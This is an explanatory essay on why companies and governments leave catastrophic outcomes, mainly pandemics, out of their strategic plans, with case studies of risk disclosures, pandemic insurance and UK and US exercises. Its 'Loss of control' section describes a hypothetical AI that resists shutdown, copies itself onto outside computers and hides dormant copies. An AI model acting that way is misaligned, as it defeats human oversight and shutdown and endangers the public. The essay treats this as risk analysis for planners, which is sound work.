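# Why organizations leave civilization-scale outcomes out of their own strategic plans

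## What does it mean to leave an outcome out of a plan?

A strategic plan is the set of documents and budgets by which an organization decides what it will do over the coming years. Some events that could overturn such a plan, such as a pandemic or a collapse of the banking system, would kill or impoverish people across whole societies and do far more damage than any one company or agency could pay for or repair. Events of this size are civilization-scale outcomes. Companies and governments usually know that these outcomes are possible, and often say so in public, but make no plans to act differently because of them. Whether an organization's plans account for such outcomes is now also a question for the companies that build advanced AI, some of which have committed to test whether their systems could undermine human control.

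American Airlines told investors in its 2018 annual report that an outbreak of Ebola, SARS, H1N1 influenza, avian flu or a similar illness could materially reduce its revenues if the disease persisted or became associated with air travel. A few pages later, the company reported that its board had approved seven share buyback programs since July 2014, totaling up to $13.0 billion, of which $1.7 billion remained available. Management acknowledged that further buybacks would reduce the airline's cash reserves, and kept the right to suspend them at any time. But the passage on buybacks doesn't mention disease or set a level of cash below which the buying would stop.

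The profit forecasts of the time also left out an outbreak. In September 2017 the chief executive, Doug Parker, said "I don't think we're ever going to lose money again", and added, as CBS News reported, that even a bad year should bring in about $3 billion before taxes. D Magazine gave the company's expected range as $3 billion to $7 billion a year and noted that management thought it could stay profitable through a recession, so a recession was about the worst case in the forecast. American Airlines (2021) reported a net loss of $8.9 billion for 2020. It had spent nearly $12 billion on buybacks between 2014 and 2019, according to the Center for Public Integrity's reading of its securities filings.

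American had money to draw on in any crisis. It ended 2018 with $7.6 billion of liquidity (cash plus undrawn credit), according to Fortune (2019). Its managers may also have had an unpublished outbreak plan. But although the company had warned its investors of a possible catastrophe, its published financial plans show no sign that the warning affected them.

### The documents and their readers

Part of the mismatch comes from the documents themselves, which do different jobs for different people.

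The passage about Ebola and SARS is a risk factor, one of the dangers to investors that a company must describe in US securities filings such as its annual report, the 10-K. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, explains in *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q* that this section in practice "focuses on the risks themselves, not how the company addresses those risks". A company can describe its response elsewhere in the filing, in management's discussion of results, where a bank might explain how it checks that it would have enough cash under various scenarios. Risk factors also have a legal use, which matters more to the company's lawyers. If investors sue after the shares disappoint, risk factors are a substantial mitigating factor, according to a LexisNexis practice guide. Both uses give the company a reason to list many dangers, but neither requires it to do anything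 about them.

A risk register is a list of things that could go wrong, usually scored by likelihood and impact, and ordinarily read by a board and the managers responsible for each entry. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is a national version for people who plan for emergencies in government, businesses and voluntary bodies. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials score the reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst version of a hazard that they still find plausible after setting aside highly unlikely extremes. Likelihood runs from 1 (below 0.2%) to 5 (above 25%), over five years for accidents and natural hazards and over two years for malicious acts, because malicious threats change faster. Impact also runs from 1 to 5 and is based on the most severe consequences across seven kinds of harm, from human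 welfare to international order.

A business continuity plan is narrower. It sets out how to keep essential work going during a disruption, and the staff who will carry it out need to read it. The guide suggests that firms prepare for a pandemic by checking their continuity plans against prolonged staff absence and broken international supply chains, and for a blackout by making sure that critical sites have working generators. The strategic plan covers whether the firm should hold more cash or stay out of a fragile market. Directors, executives and budget holders read the strategic plan, but outsiders seldom see all of it and have to infer its contents from filings, forecasts and spending, as in the American Airlines case.

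### Four tests

An outcome is in scope of a plan when the answer to each of these questions is yes:

1. Do the planners name it?
2. Does a particular person or team own it?
3. Does it change a decision or a budget?
4. Has anyone tested the response?

Naming an outcome takes the least effort, as risk factors show. Ownership means that somebody has to answer when the board asks what has happened since last year. The third test is the hardest to pass and also the hardest to judge from outside, because it depends on what the organization would have done if nobody had listed the outcome. If it would have done the same things, the entry has had no effect. The fourth test exists because a response that looks complete on paper may rely on people, supplies or powers that turn out to be missing.

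NHS England, which oversees the health service in England, comes close to passing all four tests in its treatment of cyber attacks. Marsh and Lester (2026), in *Risk management*, a paper for its board, describe a register entry with a current score, a responsible owner and a target score to reach by 2030. They also report a simulation exercise, planned for July 2026, in which a sample of NHS organizations would try to maintain critical services through a long disruption. The evidence is weakest on the budget, because Marsh and Lester write that the remedies need sustained investment but don't say that the money is available. Judging by the public record, American's treatment of pandemics passes the first test. The buybacks and the forecasts count against it on the third, though the liquidity partly offsets them, and the filing doesn't show whether it passes the second and fourth.

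One complication with the first test is that an organization can be partly ready for an event it never named. The UK government, for example, prepares for consequences that many hazards share, such as disrupted services and mass illness, and keeps stockpiles and response teams for use whatever the cause. How much this helps depends on the size of the event, since a stockpile that would last a hospital through a bad winter may last only days in a pandemic. General preparation therefore counts under the third and fourth tests if someone has checked it against an event of the right scale.

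These four tests apply to every case that follows, including AI developers and their prospectuses. They need care because organizations do not publish everything. According to the Cabinet Office, the 2023 national register is based on an internal, classified assessment, and the guide to the 2026 edition says that the public version leaves out some highly sensitive areas. In February 2026 a parliamentary question asked whether the next national register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. In the government's written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, Jarvis (2026) made no promise about the national register but said that the science department's own AI risk register already includes such scenarios. It would therefore have been wrong to conclude that the government had not recorded the risk just because the public register omits it. The answer doesn't settle the other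 three tests, since it mentions no owner, budget or exercise. When a public document doesn't mention something, the fair reading is "not shown", and a confident "no" needs evidence from inside the organization or from what it did.

### Societal and institutional risk

A register also reflects a choice about whose losses to count. *A theory of risk colonisation* (Rothstein, Huber and Gaskell, 2006) distinguishes societal risks from institutional risks. Summarizing the paper in an LSE magazine (2006), Rothstein described societal risks as threats to the public, for instance to health, safety or the environment, and institutional risks as threats to the organizations that manage those dangers: legal liability, bureaucratic failure and loss of reputation.

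The theory explains how the second kind grows out of the first. No regulator controls its field completely. Resources run short, firms break rules, and rules have unintended effects. The resulting failures harm both the public and the regulator's standing. Where oversight is loose, failures can go unnoticed until it is too late, as when British officials failed to enforce the controls on mad cow disease in abattoirs in the early 1990s. Tighter audit forces the organization to record its failures and anticipate new ones, so it must also manage its own exposure. Talking in terms of risk helps here, because giving a probability of failure acknowledges in advance that things may go wrong. Rothstein and his co-authors use the term risk colonization for the resulting spread of the language of risk into fields that few people used to think of in that way, such as probation and child welfare.

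Managing institutional risk can benefit the public if fear of blame makes officials decide more carefully, but it can also leave the public worse off. Rothstein mentions local authorities that responded to a very small danger by taking down hanging baskets, although no accidents had happened.

The theory is about regulators and assumes an idealized, tightly controlled organization, though Rothstein concedes that real ones are looser. Companies face different pressures, but the distinction is fairly easy to apply to them. Societal risk is harm to the public, and institutional risk is harm to the company's own money, reputation or legal position.

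A pandemic can rank very differently on a national risk register and on an organization's own. In March 2026 the board of NHS England asked why its strategic risk register included cyber attack but not pandemic. Marsh and Lester replied that the national register considers the whole country, while NHS England's registers focus on the organization. For NHS England as an organization, a pandemic scored below a cyber attack. The next edition of the national register, published in July, gives a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen the top impact score and a 5–25% likelihood, and assumes that up to half the population could fall ill. *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), from the BCI, a professional body for continuity planners, names a pandemic as one of the two most severe risks facing the UK.

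Marsh and Lester's answer contains two reasons, and only one concerns whose losses count. The other is that NHS England counts the preparations it has already made, so the score measures the danger that remains. Many organizations score risks this way, but the score is accurate only if the preparations work as well as expected, and an overconfident risk owner will set it too low. After the board's question, the responsible team reviewed the entry and escalated pandemic preparedness to the operational register, as a risk to the NHS's capacity to prepare for and respond to a new disease.

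### Loss of control

Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. Suppose a company lets an AI system run its data centers. The system has come to treat shutdown as an obstacle to its work, and it copies itself onto computers the company does not own. Engineers notice and switch off the original, but the copies keep running, and some lie dormant until the search dies down. To be sure of stopping them, governments would have to cut off networks and power supplies that hospitals and food distributors also need.

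The scenario is invented, but its parts come from the literature. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, describes dormant copies as one reason why containing such a system might not be enough, and warns that shutdowns could break supply chains or cut power to life-support equipment. People could also lose control without the AI resisting them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers people passively ceding control as well as AI systems actively undermining it. In one of Gruetzemacher's accidental cases, many AI systems compete for resources so fast that they drain energy supplies or financial liquidity before anyone can intervene. That would be a power crisis or a financial crash with a new cause, and Gruetzemacher proposes a circuit breaker like those that halt stock trading.

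Definitions of loss of control differ on how much has to go wrong. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by an international panel of experts, included only cases with "no clear path to regaining control". Its 2026 edition, whose definition Gruetzemacher adopts, requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) presents alongside the earlier wording, has a broader definition, in which humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A US Senate bill is broader still and includes a system that behaves contrary to its instructions. These differences matter for the first of the four tests, because a developer could truthfully say that it plans for loss of control and mean only mild failures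 that an engineer can fix quickly.

*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) grades events on two scales: how many people they harm and how badly, and how hard the harm is to stop. The mildest grade, deviation, falls below the economic threshold that US agencies use to define national-level events. Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is permanent and includes human extinction. The upper two grades belong with pandemics and systemic collapse. In all of these, the harm crosses borders and falls mostly on people who had no part in causing it, and no single company could repair it. These events also require preparation, because nobody can build a stockpile or an emergency shutdown procedure in the middle of one.

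The evidence about pandemics differs from the evidence about losing control of AI. Planners can estimate the likelihood of a pandemic from past ones. For AI, the Singapore document reports that today's systems use limited control-undermining abilities in some scenarios. It treats this as evidence about components of a loss of control, not as proof that current systems could cause a full one. The UK government classes AI among its chronic risks, the slow pressures that it assesses by a separate method, and its *Chronic Risks Analysis* lists AI alongside climate change and demographic change. The *International AI Safety Report* found in 2025 that expert opinion on the likelihood of losing control ranged from implausible to likely, and that some experts thought the chance modest but the severity high enough to warrant attention. Stix and colleagues give no probability.

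## Did companies plan for a pandemic before 2020?

American Airlines at least named the danger, but most listed companies in the United States did not, as Loughran and McDonald (2023) found in *Management disclosure of risk factors and COVID-19*. They used 10-Ks filed in 2018 in which their software could find a risk factor section, which the SEC does not require of smaller companies. They excluded health care and drug companies, which write about disease as part of their business. They then searched the remaining 2,427 filings for 18 terms, including "pandemic", "epidemic", "SARS", "Ebola", "fear of contagion" and "health concerns".

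Only 509 filings, just under 21%, used any of the terms. "Pandemic" appeared in 12.6% of them, "epidemic" in 6.6% and "Ebola" in about 0.5%. Companies that used the terms did so about twice on average. The four that used them most did business mainly in Asia, where SARS had struck. CNO Financial Group, an insurer, used "pandemic" more often than any other company, but its two paragraphs on disasters and pandemics contain no specifics.

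Some companies that left out disease did list other rare events. Southwest Airlines named earthquakes, tornadoes, acts of war and computer viruses in nine pages on its risks, but used none of the 18 terms. Bed Bath & Beyond listed natural disasters, civil disturbances and terrorism. In Roddel's University of Notre Dame article *Most firms neglected to include pandemic in annual risk assessments*, McDonald argues that more companies should have put pandemics alongside "earthquakes, asteroids and volcanoes". Nobody seems to have counted how many filings named each hazard, so the comparison relies on examples.

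### Which industries gave a warning

Restaurants and hotels warned most often, with 75% of filings using at least one term. Food companies followed at 68%, and candy and soda companies at 50%. The share was about 30% in retail and below 6% among oil companies. No company in textiles, coal, gold, or shipbuilding and railroad equipment used any of the terms.

Loughran and McDonald then compared these shares with stock returns between February 3 and March 23, 2020. If managers had judged their exposure well, the industries that warned most should have lost most, and warnings and returns would have had a strong negative correlation. The correlation was slightly positive, at 0.137, and too small to distinguish from zero with fewer than fifty industries. They conclude that managers could not identify their own exposure.

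That conclusion is probably too strong. Oil stocks fell by nearly 60%, the worst result of any industry, but Saudi Arabia and Russia were fighting a price war at the time. The search term "health concerns" may also have picked up soda companies' warnings about sugar, and food and soda stocks held up better than almost any others. Both problems raise the correlation. Hotels and restaurants, whose exposure was easiest to foresee, did warn more than any other industry.

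MacDonald, Endres-Dighe and colleagues (2021), in *Majority of Fortune 500 Companies in 2018 Did Not Recognize Risk*, searched the risk factors in 10-K annual reports from 463 of the 2018 Fortune 500 for three words. They checked by hand that each mention concerned disease. "Pandemic" appeared in 154 filings (33%), "epidemic" in 15% and "outbreak" in 13%. Of the 69 financial companies, 37 used "pandemic", compared with 11 of the 58 energy companies. None of the 11 companies that make vehicles and parts used any of the three words, although the industry depends on imported components. COVID-19 shut plants run by Ford, Tesla and others early in 2020.

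Two more counts cover filings made closer to the pandemic. For *The invisible risk*, Schoenfeld (2020) read the latest annual reports of 492 S&P 500 companies by hand, because companies describe the danger in many ways that a word search can miss, such as "health scares". KLU's *COVID-19 Paper*, a summary of research at Kühne Logistics University, covers more than 3,400 reports filed in 2019.

| Count | Filings | What counted as a mention | Share |
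|---|---|---|---|
| Loughran and McDonald | 2,427 filed in 2018, health industries excluded | Any of 18 terms | 21% |
| MacDonald and colleagues | 463 from the 2018 Fortune 500 | The word "pandemic" | 33% |
| Schoenfeld | 492 from the S&P 500, latest before January 2020 | Pandemics or a related risk, judged by a reader | 46% |
| KLU | Over 3,400 filed in 2019 | A warning about a pandemic | 19% |

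The figures probably differ because of company size and method. The two higher figures are for very large companies, and the highest also relied on a human reader. In every count, more than half of the companies left pandemics out.

### What a mention or an omission is worth

Most of the companies that mentioned pandemics before 2020 did so in a standard list of possible cataclysms, according to Morningstar's *Most Firms Failed to Disclose Pandemic Risk* (2020). One company warned that events including hurricanes, fires, "pandemic outbreaks" and terrorist acts could hurt its results. A lawyer can add such a warning without consulting anyone in operations, so it may be little evidence that the company had planned for a pandemic.

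It is also hard to tell why a company left pandemics out of its filing. The SEC's rules at the time required companies not to present risks that could apply to any issuer, and a pandemic threatens nearly all of them, so a careful lawyer could have removed the warning. Loughran and McDonald argue instead that the threat of shareholder lawsuits gives managers every reason to list broad risks exhaustively. Both pressures are real, and it is difficult to say which has more influence in a typical legal department. Southwest's nine pages did not warn investors about disease, but that is poor evidence that the company had no plan for it.

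Direct evidence about plans is scarcer. Before a panel on pandemics at Davos in 2010, the organizers circulated a survey in which 60% of chief executives believed the threat of a global outbreak was real, but only 20% had an emergency plan. The survey was ten years old by the time of Covid, and the figures come without a sample size or any account of what counted as a plan.

### How the share prices behaved

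Schoenfeld found no sign that companies that disclosed pandemic risk came through 2020 in better shape, as they might have if they had also prepared for it. About 95% of the S&P 500 companies lost value between January 2 and March 20, 2020, and the average fall was 32% whether or not a company had named pandemics as a risk. Mentioning pandemics also didn't predict how much a company's share price would swing, even after Schoenfeld allowed for industry and size. In *Before and after the pandemic* (2020), an article from Tuck, Schoenfeld's business school, Schoenfeld says one could argue that the risk factors were "virtually useless" going into the pandemic.

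That may be right for investors. But the result is ambiguous as evidence about planning, because the companies that gave a warning were probably more exposed to begin with. A well-prepared cruise line could fall as far as a completely unprepared software company.

The research at Kühne Logistics University suggests that companies that had warned of a pandemic were more exposed to one. Their shares were more volatile in the first half of 2020. They lost more on bad news, such as the ban on travel from Europe in March, and gained more on good news, such as the $2 trillion stimulus package. This contradicts Schoenfeld's finding on volatility. The larger sample and longer period may explain the difference, since Schoenfeld looked only at very large companies and stopped before the stimulus. A follow-up, *Are Disclosures of Pandemics as a Source of Risk Informative?* (Theile, Hoberg and Singhal,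 2021), studied 792 companies that had disclosed the risk in their 2019 reports. The volatility of their shares rose by a median of 6% to 10% more than it otherwise would have, but it rose less at companies with high liquidity, meaning more money at hand.

### What ordinary insurance covered

A company's insurance is clearer evidence of planning than its filings, because insurance costs money. Business interruption insurance replaces income that a company loses when a disaster stops its work. But most policies require the disaster to damage property, and a virus can empty a hotel without damaging it. Marsh, an insurance broker, told clients in its 2018 guide *Pandemic Readiness* that this insurance would not cover business lost to fear of a disease. Some companies had bought an extension for communicable disease, but it could require a government order closing the insured site, and it paid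 only up to a separate, lower limit.

After SARS, insurers further limited coverage for disease. In 2006 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, issued a clause that excludes losses from any virus or bacterium that can cause illness. Insurers that added it no longer had to argue about whether a contaminated building counted as damaged. Where policies neither included nor excluded disease, insurers denied the Covid claims, and several prominent restaurants sued.

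The insurers had a reason beyond saving money on claims. Gunther Kraut, who ran the epidemic unit at the German reinsurer Munich Re, explained it by comparing pandemics with hailstorms. A reinsurer, which insures other insurers, can cover car insurers in both Munich and Paris against a freak hailstorm with less money in reserve than the two would need separately, because the cities will rarely be hit in the same year. It loses this advantage in a pandemic, which reaches every city at once.

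Munich Re had this problem in its own life insurance business. From late 2011, Kraut's team looked for investors who, in return for a yearly payment, would take on some of the company's losses in a pandemic so severe that it was expected about once in 500 years. By 2013 it had found enough, starting with a large Australian pension fund. Pension funds suited the deal because they lose money when people live longer than expected, so a deadly pandemic would lower their costs just as they had to pay Munich Re.

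### PathogenRX

Kraut then wanted to offer other businesses the same protection. Munich Re worked with Metabiota, an epidemic-modeling company founded by the virologist Nathan Wolfe, and with Marsh, which sold the policy in the United States as PathogenRX. The policy went on sale in May 2018, as Insurance Journal reported in *New Marsh Coverage Protects Businesses From Pandemic Losses* (2018).

PathogenRX based its triggers on data about the outbreak itself and didn't require property damage. The data included an index in which Metabiota scored each disease from 0 to 100 by how much it would frighten the public. Fear mattered because it could empty hotels even where few people were ill. According to one account, the policy paid a preset sum as soon as the outbreak crossed a threshold, with no need to file a claim. Marsh instead described cover that would fully compensate a client for a loss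 it could demonstrate. Both accounts may be accurate, since the terms varied from client to client.

Marsh offered pandemic insurance to the industries with the most to lose. In a statement to Congress, its chief executive listed aviation, construction, gaming, hospitality and retail among them (Doyle, 2020). Marsh also had a version for public bodies (Marsh, 2018). The price depended on the client and could add millions of dollars a year to an insurance bill. Metabiota estimated that a severe pandemic lasting months would reduce one large hotel group's annual profit by $300 million to $800 million. The group's chief risk officer wanted the insurance, but the group turned it down.

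Nearly every other company also declined to buy the policy. "As far as I know, nobody bought the policy", Wolfe said in 2020. Kraut knew of one US health care company that had bought some pandemic protection, from an insurer that later stopped selling it for lack of interest. Clients told the sales teams that nothing like this had happened in a hundred years, or that they would budget for it next year. Finance chiefs did not want to be the first in their industry to take on the expense. When buyers came forward in January 2020, Kraut decided not to sell.

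A company could have had good reasons to turn down PathogenRX. The policy was new and expensive, it had been on the market for about a year and a half, and shareholders, who can lose no more than they invested, had less reason to pay for protection against ruin. A company could also protect itself by holding more cash. Marsh's 2018 guide recommended this to hotels and restaurants, and warned that airlines might be "effectively shut down" and have to live on their reserves. But the clients in these accounts said that a pandemic was unlikely or that their budget was full, not that they had set money aside. The accounts come from people who were trying to sell the policy, and they may remember the weaker excuses best.

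### The four tests, and the next pandemic

Between a fifth and a half of listed companies, depending on who counted and how, pass the first test by naming a pandemic. Public documents rarely show whether anyone owned the risk, which is the second test. The hotel group is an exception because its chief risk officer had taken up the danger and argued for buying the insurance, but the group still failed the third test on that decision. For most other companies the third test is "not shown", though the fact that almost none bought the insurance is evidence against them. The fourth is "not shown" for almost all companies because they seldom publish their exercises, though governments sometimes do.

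Some organizations clearly pass the third test, because they took the possibility of a pandemic seriously enough to act on it. Wimbledon insisted on pandemic cover after SARS, and when it canceled the 2020 tennis tournament it stood to collect about $140 million. Insurers excluded viruses from their policies, and Munich Re paid investors to share the losses. The exclusions protected the insurers' own solvency, though, and left the losses with their customers.

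Once the pandemic began, almost every company mentioned it. Larcker, Lynch and colleagues (2020), in *The Spread of COVID-19 Disclosures*, found that 99.6% of 3,644 listed companies had done so by the end of May 2020. Most often the mention was a disclaimer attached to forecasts, as the same researchers wrote for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, with the virus as one item in a generic list. Intelligize's *COVID-19 Drives 600% Increase in Disease-Related Risk Factors* (2020) put the number of 10-Ks with a risk factor on epidemics and disease at 1,366, up from 190 a year earlier. (Its category must be narrower than a word search, or the earlier figure would be higher.)

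Many of these warnings were about COVID-19, which had already arrived. National Beverage, which makes La Croix sparkling water, told investors in July 2020 that "the current COVID-19 pandemic" might close its plants or disrupt its suppliers. A risk factor worded that way goes out of date when the pandemic ends. The counts all stop in 2020, so they don't show whether companies later rewrote such passages to cover a different disease or spent money preparing for one.

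The insurance market provides a little evidence about whether companies are planning for the next pandemic. In the spring of 2020 Kraut's unit received hundreds of requests for cover against a future outbreak, and Marsh (2021) was still offering PathogenRX a year later. However, requesting cover costs nothing, and insurers offer only limited cover for the reason Kraut gave. Marsh's *Building Pandemic Resilience* concluded that insurers alone could not fully protect businesses in the next pandemic, and Doyle asked Congress for a partnership in which the government would share the losses.

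## Did governments plan for the disasters they predicted?

Governments have a stronger reason than companies to plan for a pandemic, because they are responsible for a whole population and pay much of the cost. From 2005 until just before Covid-19, officials in the United Kingdom consistently ranked pandemic influenza as the most significant civil emergency the country faced. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, an official estimated in a briefing note that the chance of a pandemic was 3% in any year, based on three pandemics in the twentieth century, and that a reasonable worst case would kill 750,000 people. The official assured Hancock that the department had contingency plans.

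Hallett (2024) concluded in *Module 1 report* that the UK was ill prepared for a catastrophic emergency of any kind, although in 2019 many people in Britain and abroad believed it was among the best-prepared countries in the world. Heather Hallett chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which can compel officials to testify and hand over documents, so the report gives a rare inside view of government planning.

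### Two scenarios and the gap between them

UK planners described each kind of disaster with a single reasonable worst-case scenario. For infectious disease they had two, one for an influenza pandemic and one for any other new disease.

| Year of assessment | Influenza pandemic | Other new disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 deaths, half the population ill | 200 deaths, 2,000 ill |
| 2016 | 750,000 deaths, half the population ill | 101 to 1,000 deaths, 2,000 to 10,000 ill |
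| 2019 | 820,000 deaths, half the population ill | 200 deaths, 2,000 ill |

The smaller scenario came from the SARS outbreak of 2002–2003. In 2013, an expert committee told the health department that a similar outbreak was likely, but that the committee could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond that. The department still based the scenario on SARS alone. As a result, nobody had to plan for a disease other than influenza that could spread as widely as influenza, as COVID-19 did in 2020.

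Officials also treated countermeasures differently in the two scenarios. In the influenza scenario, they left out the effect of countermeasures because it would depend on the virus. In the smaller outbreak scenario, at least in 2019, they assumed that basic contact tracing would bring the disease under control. A planner working from these scenarios would prepare to trace the contacts of a few thousand patients, or to cope with hundreds of thousands of deaths, and would have no reason to ask whether tracing could work on a larger outbreak.

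Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response to the mild influenza pandemic of 2009, worried that readers would mistake a reasonable worst case for a prediction. In 2013 Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the prime minister that departments used the national risk assessment fairly well for handling disasters but only "variably" for preventing them. He made the same point to Cabinet Office officials twice in 2014. Katharine Hammond, who from 2016 ran the Cabinet Office unit that produced the assessments, told the Inquiry that the unit lacked the capacity to work through several pandemic scenarios. Its approach was to build general capabilities and adapt them quickly.

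Hammond's defense has some merit. Experts throughout the Western world regarded influenza as the greatest threat. Two of the Inquiry's expert witnesses, Jimmy Whitworth and Charlotte Hammer, thought it unreasonable to expect full preparation for an unknown disease on the scale of Covid-19. But Whitworth also said a coronavirus pandemic had been a "reasonable bet" before 2020, since two other coronavirus diseases, SARS and MERS, had caused serious outbreaks. Adding one large scenario for a disease other than influenza would have cost far less than full preparation.

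### What the 2011 strategy prepared for

The UK's only pandemic strategy, from 2011, assumed that half the population would have symptoms and that 2.5% of those people would die if no treatment worked. In the UK's 2020 population of 67 million, that means up to 837,500 deaths. The aim was to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks, perhaps half of them within three weeks at the peak.

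The planners thought it almost certainly impossible to contain a new virus abroad or on arrival, and they expected local measures to do little to slow it. Their plan relied on hand-washing, advice to stay at home and voluntary compliance, and aimed to let healthy people carry on with their normal lives as far as possible. It did not mention suppression, in which a government cuts transmission enough to make infections fall. Under this plan, a well-prepared country would be able to manage several hundred thousand deaths but would not try to prevent most of them.

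Hancock, who had been responsible for the strategy for about 18 months when the pandemic began, told the Inquiry that this "flawed doctrine" was a bigger error than planning for influenza instead of a coronavirus. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, partly agreed. He believed officials had thought too little about stopping a pandemic but were right to have a plan for when everything else failed. The 2011 premise may be correct for a very infectious influenza, but officials did not recheck it. They never revised the strategy after the outbreaks of Ebola and MERS, and the "refresh" they discussed in 2018 and 2019 would have changed little.

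When Covid-19 arrived, the government in effect abandoned the strategy and improvised a lockdown. The Treasury had no plan for supporting the economy through one, because it planned only for financial and economic emergencies. George Osborne, chancellor until 2016, said that as far as he knew no Western finance ministry had such a plan, and that nobody had thought lockdowns possible until China began one.

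### Exercise Cygnus

The government did test its plans in Exercise Cygnus, which involved more than 950 people over three days in October 2016. They came from 13 government departments, the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, the health service, eight local emergency partnerships and six prisons. *Annex B* (2020), Public Health England's report on the exercise, describes how participants mostly worked from their usual desks, kept in touch by telephone and email, and prepared for four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee. The scenario began in week seven of an influenza pandemic, when the government had ordered a vaccine but not yet received it. The pandemic could affect half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths.

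Public Health England concluded that the country's plans, policies and capability were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". The 2011 pandemic strategy referred to some plans and organizations that no longer existed. Some bodies had no written plan and relied on what their staff remembered of the 2009 pandemic. Hospitals intended to free beds by moving patients into social care, but local responders doubted that it could support them. Participants considered mass burials and the rationing of treatment, but apparently not how the public would react.

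Because Cygnus was set in week seven of a pandemic, participants had no opportunity to practice stopping or suppressing the virus at the start, as Hallett points out. The exercise therefore rested on the same main assumption as the strategy it was supposed to test.

A smaller exercise more closely resembled the 2020 pandemic. In February 2016, Exercise Alice simulated a MERS outbreak that grew from three patients to 50. Participants discussed quarantine, using hotels for isolation, and South Korea's 2015 MERS outbreak. They listed 12 actions, including a plan to scale up testing and a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation. The health department did not assign the actions to anyone. It partly completed some, but never produced the requested briefing on South Korea or planned for quarantine.

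### What happened to the 22 lessons

Cygnus produced 22 detailed lessons. In February 2017, Prime Minister Theresa May told a National Security Council subcommittee that pandemic influenza was the greatest risk the UK faced. The subcommittee agreed that the government should consider keeping non-essential workers at home, plan for pandemics with different characteristics, and look at more radical ways to control transmission. A new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board was to do the work, but its officials left all three points out of their plan.

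The subcommittee never met again. The board missed its early 2018 deadline and did not meet for a year from November 2018. A progress table from June 2020 lists 14 of the 22 lessons as incomplete.

In October 2020, however, a minister told Parliament that the government had accepted all 22 recommendations and "acted on each", according to Parallel Parliament (2020), a website that republishes parliamentary records. *Annex A*, a UK government note on the exercise, likewise says that the government's pandemic plans took forward actions on all 22. The government could have acted on every lesson without finishing the work. In a tracking paper released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), officials matched the lessons to the board's work, a second influenza program and "business-as-usual" activities, a basis on which almost any lesson could count as under way.

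Some of the work was useful. Officials had drafted an emergency bill, which became the basis of the Coronavirus Act 2020, and had done some planning for excess deaths. They had not finished planning for extra capacity in hospitals and social care, a serious weakness identified during Cygnus.

Many witnesses blamed competing work. From late 2018 the Cabinet Office moved staff to Operation Yellowhammer, the preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal, and in January 2019 its emergencies unit paused all but a few other activities. Competing work cannot be the whole explanation, because Hammond had already complained in August 2017 that the program lacked resources, and the original deadline had passed before Yellowhammer displaced the program's work. Oliver Dowden, a Cabinet Office minister at the time, argued that Yellowhammer had made the country "match fit" by adding about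 15,000 staff who could move to the pandemic response. The government also gained larger stocks of critical medicines and a better understanding of supply chains. These gains probably helped, but they did not give the country a way to test and trace on a large scale.

The Cabinet Office often had to rearrange its priorities for emergencies, though Yellowhammer was an extreme case. One official counted at least 32 such emergencies since 2009. A small emergencies unit is nearly always dealing with a current crisis, which will usually take priority over planning for an event with a 3% annual chance.

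Few people outside government knew enough to object. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, obtained the Cygnus report only because another body went to court in 2020, and it first heard of Alice in 2022. Inside government, Hancock told the Inquiry that hearing about the readiness board had reassured him because it suggested that everything was in hand.

Risk registers could have the same effect. The Welsh Government's register covered only institutional risks, meaning threats to the government's ability to do its job. In 2014 the register named pandemic influenza as an example of the hazards facing Wales. By 2019 officials had grouped every kind of emergency under the term "disruption event", and their scores implied that they had become better at limiting the impact of a pandemic. Andrew Goodall, who later became the Welsh Government's most senior civil servant, admitted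 that the entries probably gave "inappropriate assurance".

The UK named pandemic influenza as a risk and rehearsed a response on a scale that few companies could match. The health department was formally responsible for the risk, but nobody was responsible for the actions from Alice. The UK failed mainly on the third of the four tests. Cygnus showed that the response would not work, yet more than three years later, work on most of its lessons was unfinished.

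The UK government (2025) conceded part of the criticism in its formal response to Hallett, accepting that the country "was not as prepared as it should have been". Its 2022 risk assessment had already introduced more general pandemic scenarios. But Markson (2025) reported in *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* that ministers had avoided creating the independent statutory body that Hallett considered most important. In April 2025, McFadden (2025), the minister responsible, promised Hallett a review explaining how the government would bring more independent scrutiny into the system.

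### Crimson Contagion

The United States ran a large influenza exercise, called Crimson Contagion, only months before Covid-19. The City of Chicago (2019) listed four events in the exercise, from a discussion among staff of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) in January 2019 to a four-day simulation in August. According to HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), the simulation involved 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 87 hospitals and more than 100 private health organizations. The imaginary virus was a new strain of bird flu that had begun to pass between people. HuffPost, relying on the *New York Times*, reported that it started in China and spread with tourists. Officials in the scenario declared a pandemic 47 days after the first outbreak, and by then they expected 110 million Americans to fall ill.

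HHS found that it was supposed to lead the federal response but had no mechanism for giving tasks to other departments. It would also need more than $10 billion immediately for vaccines and other supplies. The federal disaster fund would probably be unavailable, because an influenza pandemic does not count as a major disaster under the Stafford Act, the main US disaster law, so HHS would have to ask Congress for the money. While it waited, other countries could buy up the available masks and drugs, and the United States could not make enough of its own. States were unsure how to request supplies, and they closed schools at different times, which confused the participants.

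HuffPost reported that the Trump administration did little about many of these lessons. Pulse Uganda's *Before virus outbreak, a cascade of warnings went unheeded* blames the distance between the people in charge and the planners, who worked many layers down in the bureaucracy. The planners' sense of urgency apparently never reached the top of the executive branch or Congress.

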